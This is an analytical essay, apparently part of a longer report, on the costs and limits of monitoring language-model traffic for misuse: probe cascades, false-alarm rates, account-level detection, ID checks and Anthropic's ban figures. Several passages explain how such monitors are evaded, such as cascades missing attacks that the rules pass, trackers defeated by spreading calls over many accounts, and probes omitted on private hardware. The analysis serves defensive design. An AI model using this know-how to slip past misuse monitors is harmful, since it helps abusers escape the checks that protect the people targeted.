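A hundredth of a cent pays for very little checking by a language model. Having Haiku 5.5 read all 1,800 tokens of a typical call costs $0.00018, or 83% of the price of the call, and writing a verdict adds to that. Checking every Haiku call with a second Haiku call would nearly double a company's costs.

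The imbalance can be worse for smaller models. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tested ways to guard a model with 3 billion parameters, and two of the three standard guard models it considered had 7 and 8 billion. Guards that large do more arithmetic per token than the model they protect. A probe attached to the model was more than twice as fast as the smallest guard, which had 780 million parameters.

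When a cascade starts with a probe, its cost per call is roughly the cost of the probe plus the cost of the second check multiplied by the share of calls that reach it. Suppose the probe passes on 5.5% of calls, as Anthropic's does. At its old list price, Haiku 4.5 costs $0.0018 to read a typical call, so using it for the second check averages $0.0001 per monitored call, again 46% of the price of a Haiku 5.5 call. If the developer builds the second check from Haiku 5.5 instead, the average falls to $0.00001, or a little under 5%.

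The probe might add another 5% if the delays measured on Beam carried over to a small model, though nobody has shown that they do. On these assumptions, monitoring every call on the small tier would cost about a tenth of the price of the calls. A developer could afford that, but the expense would be noticeable when competitors charge the same prices.

A marketplace that passes calls to other companies' models can't use this saving, because it doesn't have those models' internal numbers. To get such numbers, it would have to run the text through a model of its own. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model and notes that the usual cost advantage no longer directly applies, because the second model has to process everything again.

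Probes also need upkeep. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the internal patterns of one version of a model. Even a change that only makes the model cheaper to run could affect the probe, so a careful developer would test it again after each update. The developer pays for this testing once per version, so it adds less to the cost of each call on a small model with a billion calls a day than on a frontier model with fifty million.

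Long conversations also raise the cost of monitoring. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the cost of a language-model monitor comes mainly from the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, each charged at its own price. A monitor that reads each message once has a reading cost proportional to the length of the conversation, but one that rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives costs far more. For a conversation of 94 messages averaging 50 tokens, the first monitor reads 4,700 tokens and the second reads about 223,000. Caching narrows the gap, but rereading, which lets the monitor follow how a conversation develops, still costs more.

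The closest thing to a real budget for this monitoring comes from web security. *Escalate or Close* (2026) estimates that a service with ten million web requests a day would pay about $93,000 a year to have the fast model Jev screen them all for attacks. At the same rate, screening a billion requests a day would cost $9.3 million a year. Those requests were at most 1,000 characters long, so a typical call to a language model, which is longer, would cost more to screen.

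The study also shows the weakness of cascades. Fixed rules that passed only the most suspicious fifth of the traffic to Jev cut the number of Jev calls by about 80%. But the cascade caught 73% of recently discovered attacks, compared with 98% when Jev read everything, because Jev never received the attacks that the rules classified as normal.

Whether a check is worth its price depends on how much harm the average call does. In the earlier invented comparison of the tiers, the small tier's billion daily calls caused $100,000 of harm, or a hundredth of a cent per call. A $0.0001 check on every call would cost $100,000 a day, so even a perfect one would only break even. A $0.00001 check that stopped 90% of the harm would prevent harm worth nine times its cost. On the frontier tier in the same example, the $0.0001 check would cost $5,000 a day and could prevent $4.5 million of harm.

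These sums include the costs and benefits to everyone. The developer pays for the checks, but other people bear most of the harm, so a developer that considers only its own finances may run fewer checks than would be worthwhile overall.

### Why most flags are false

Even a cheap, accurate classifier has trouble with very rare abuse. Suppose a model handles a billion calls a day, one in 100,000 is abusive, and a classifier catches 90% of the abusive calls but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

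| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless | 999,990,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | about 1,009,000 |

Only 0.9% of the flags are correct. If a person spent one minute on each flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 16,800 hours, or a full working day for 2,100 people. At $20 an hour, that would cost $336,000 a day, while a billion typical calls on Haiku 5.5 bring in only $217,000. At close to this rate of abuse, reviewing every flag by hand on the small tier would therefore cost more than the calls bring in. On the frontier tier, the same calls would bring in about $17 million, and the review would cost about 2% of that.

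If the classifier caught all 10,000 abusive calls, the share of flags that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting false alarms would raise it much more, to nearly half at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

When abuse is rare, the best classifier may be one that misses many harmful requests but raises few false alarms. On isolated hacking requests at a strict setting, the probe tested by Alfano and colleagues caught 67.6% of harmful ones and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught only 57.6% but flagged one of the 750. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, about 0.4% of Kimi K3's flags would be correct, compared with 0.03% of the probe's. One false alarm is too few to estimate Kimi K3's rate precisely. Both classifiers would do better on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the test were all about security.

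A second automated check can remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would also flag 8,100 of the 9,000 abusive calls but only about 1,000 of the million harmless ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, two classifiers often get the same requests wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of check.

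What the developer does with a flag matters as much as its accuracy. Refusing a million harmless calls out of a billion is a nuisance, but users can rephrase and carry on. Banning people on the same evidence would be far worse. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, a customer who made 1,000 harmless calls a month would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so banning customers after a single flag would remove most regular customers within a month.

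All these numbers depend on the rate of abuse, which varies greatly between uses. A provider can be excused for missing a few thousand scam messages in a billion calls because they are so rare. xAI did not have that excuse when about half of Grok's image replies were sexualized. A classifier for sexualized images would rarely have been wrong, and xAI would not have needed reviewers to see the problem.

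### Watching accounts

Better classifiers can't catch all bulk fraud, because a single message often looks harmless, as those from the dating apps did.

Many weak signs can add up to strong evidence when they come from one account. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless calls and 1% of the calls in a spam operation. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 10,000 calls an honest account would collect about 10 flags and the spammer's about 100, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. Honest customers with unusual work, such as a company that trains staff to recognize phishing, could still collect flags constantly, so a high count is a reason to review an account but doesn't prove abuse.

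*Magnet* (2026) applies the same idea to harmful projects that a user splits into innocent-looking pieces. It keeps a running record of the abilities a user has put together across separate sessions and ignores the user's stated goals. But it follows a single user ID and assumes the attacker doesn't open a second account. If the spammer above spread the 10,000 calls over 1,000 accounts, the accounts would average a tenth of a flag each, and most would have none.

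Account-level detection therefore needs information that a per-call classifier doesn't, starting with records of past calls. A billion typical calls a day produce about 7 terabytes of text, and storing a month of them would cost about $4,300 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte, a common price for cloud storage. That is negligible next to the cost of having a model read them, so the obstacles to keeping records are privacy and contracts rather than cost.

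Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes how Anthropic has some users photograph an identity document and scan their face through a service called Persona. Scam gangs often pay $70 to $100 for identity documents. If each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February had needed a set, the identities alone would have cost at least $1.7 million. AkiraBot's 420,000 spam messages would cost about $91 to write today, so buying even one identity could nearly double the spammer's bill.

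But such checks are too expensive to use on everyone. Assuming one costs the developer $1, that is the price of about 4,600 typical calls on Haiku 5.5, and a hobbyist might never make that many. A sensible rule would require identification only above a certain volume or after suspicious activity. This would leave most small customers alone, but it would also encourage abusers to keep each account just below the limit.

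The developer then has to link accounts that belong together by looking for a shared payment card, device or network address, or the same unusual instructions. Each kind of link can be wrong. For example, students at one university share a network, and thousands of unrelated companies copy the same published prompt.

The AI company can't see some of the evidence. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could see the messages, the app stores were better placed to see the purchases and complaints, and the banks could see where the money went. Each alone might have seen nothing clearly criminal. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A tip that leads a bank to close an account may hurt a fraudster more than a ban from Claude, since new payment accounts are harder to get than new text. For the same reason, a mistaken tip could hurt an honest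 business much more than a mistaken ban would.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
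| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These are the largest enforcement numbers in the debate over high-volume misuse, but readers can learn very little about that misuse from them. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason or by model. The grounds include breaking its commercial or consumer terms and using Claude from an unsupported country, so a ban on a student in Moscow counts the same as a ban on a fraud gang in Cambodia. The total could have risen because abuse grew, detection improved, Claude gained users or someone began using a script to open millions of accounts. Readers also can't calculate a ban rate without the total number of accounts.

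A count of accounts also doesn't measure calls. Eleven million accounts that Anthropic closed before anyone used them would matter less than one account used to send a million scam messages.

The appeals give only a rough idea of how often the bans were mistaken. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.37% of all bans were wrong. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably in between, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but some give up or open an account with a competitor. Anthropic may also have rejected some valid appeals, and others may have been undecided when it published the figures.

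Between the two most recent periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about twenty-five-fold. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, so either the new bans were less accurate or Anthropic became more willing to admit mistakes.

Reviewing only appeals is much more affordable than reviewing every flag. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would keep about 64 people busy for six months, compared with the 2,100 needed to review every flag in the example above. But this approach makes the people harmed by errors responsible for getting them corrected.

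### Privacy, mistakes and unmonitored models

A company can't be forced to hand over data it has already deleted, but government agencies can seek the records it keeps to find spammers. A US agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, although it needs separate legal authority to see the data, and some national security demands can cover the content of conversations. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024. That is a small number, but the conversations can be sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles.

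A developer can reduce this risk by storing less data. Call counts, classifier scores and a coded fingerprint of each prompt would be enough to detect that a thousand accounts are sending nearly the same message, but not to determine whether it is a scam or a popular homework question. Keeping the full text only for accounts that already look suspicious is a reasonable compromise, though the developer would lose the text of a campaign's early messages.

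Identity checks create their own mistakes. In October 2026, people reported that Anthropic had banned them right after they uploaded a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, used it for work, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country, not nationality. Another user reported receiving a letter that mentioned "a large number of signals" but didn't name a violation. Someone who isn't told why they were banned can't easily write a convincing appeal. These reports are unconfirmed, and Anthropic hadn't commented on them. It has said that it uses verification for security and compliance, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

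Strict monitoring may also push abusers toward open-weight models. Suppose a developer stops 90% of the abuse on its service, but 80% of the people it stops carry on just as effectively elsewhere. Total harm then falls by only 18%, while honest customers still face all the false alarms and loss of privacy. The share of abusers who actually move is unknown, though it is probably highest for simple spam.

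Open-weight models can be monitored too. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free software library that lets anyone who hosts such a model run probes on live traffic and stop an answer before the next token. Hosting companies could use it at little cost, and many small-time spammers would rather rent a model than set up their own hardware. People who run a model on a private graphics card can leave the probes out. Against misuse by these people, the remaining defenses are those that don't depend on the AI company, such as email filters, app stores and banks.
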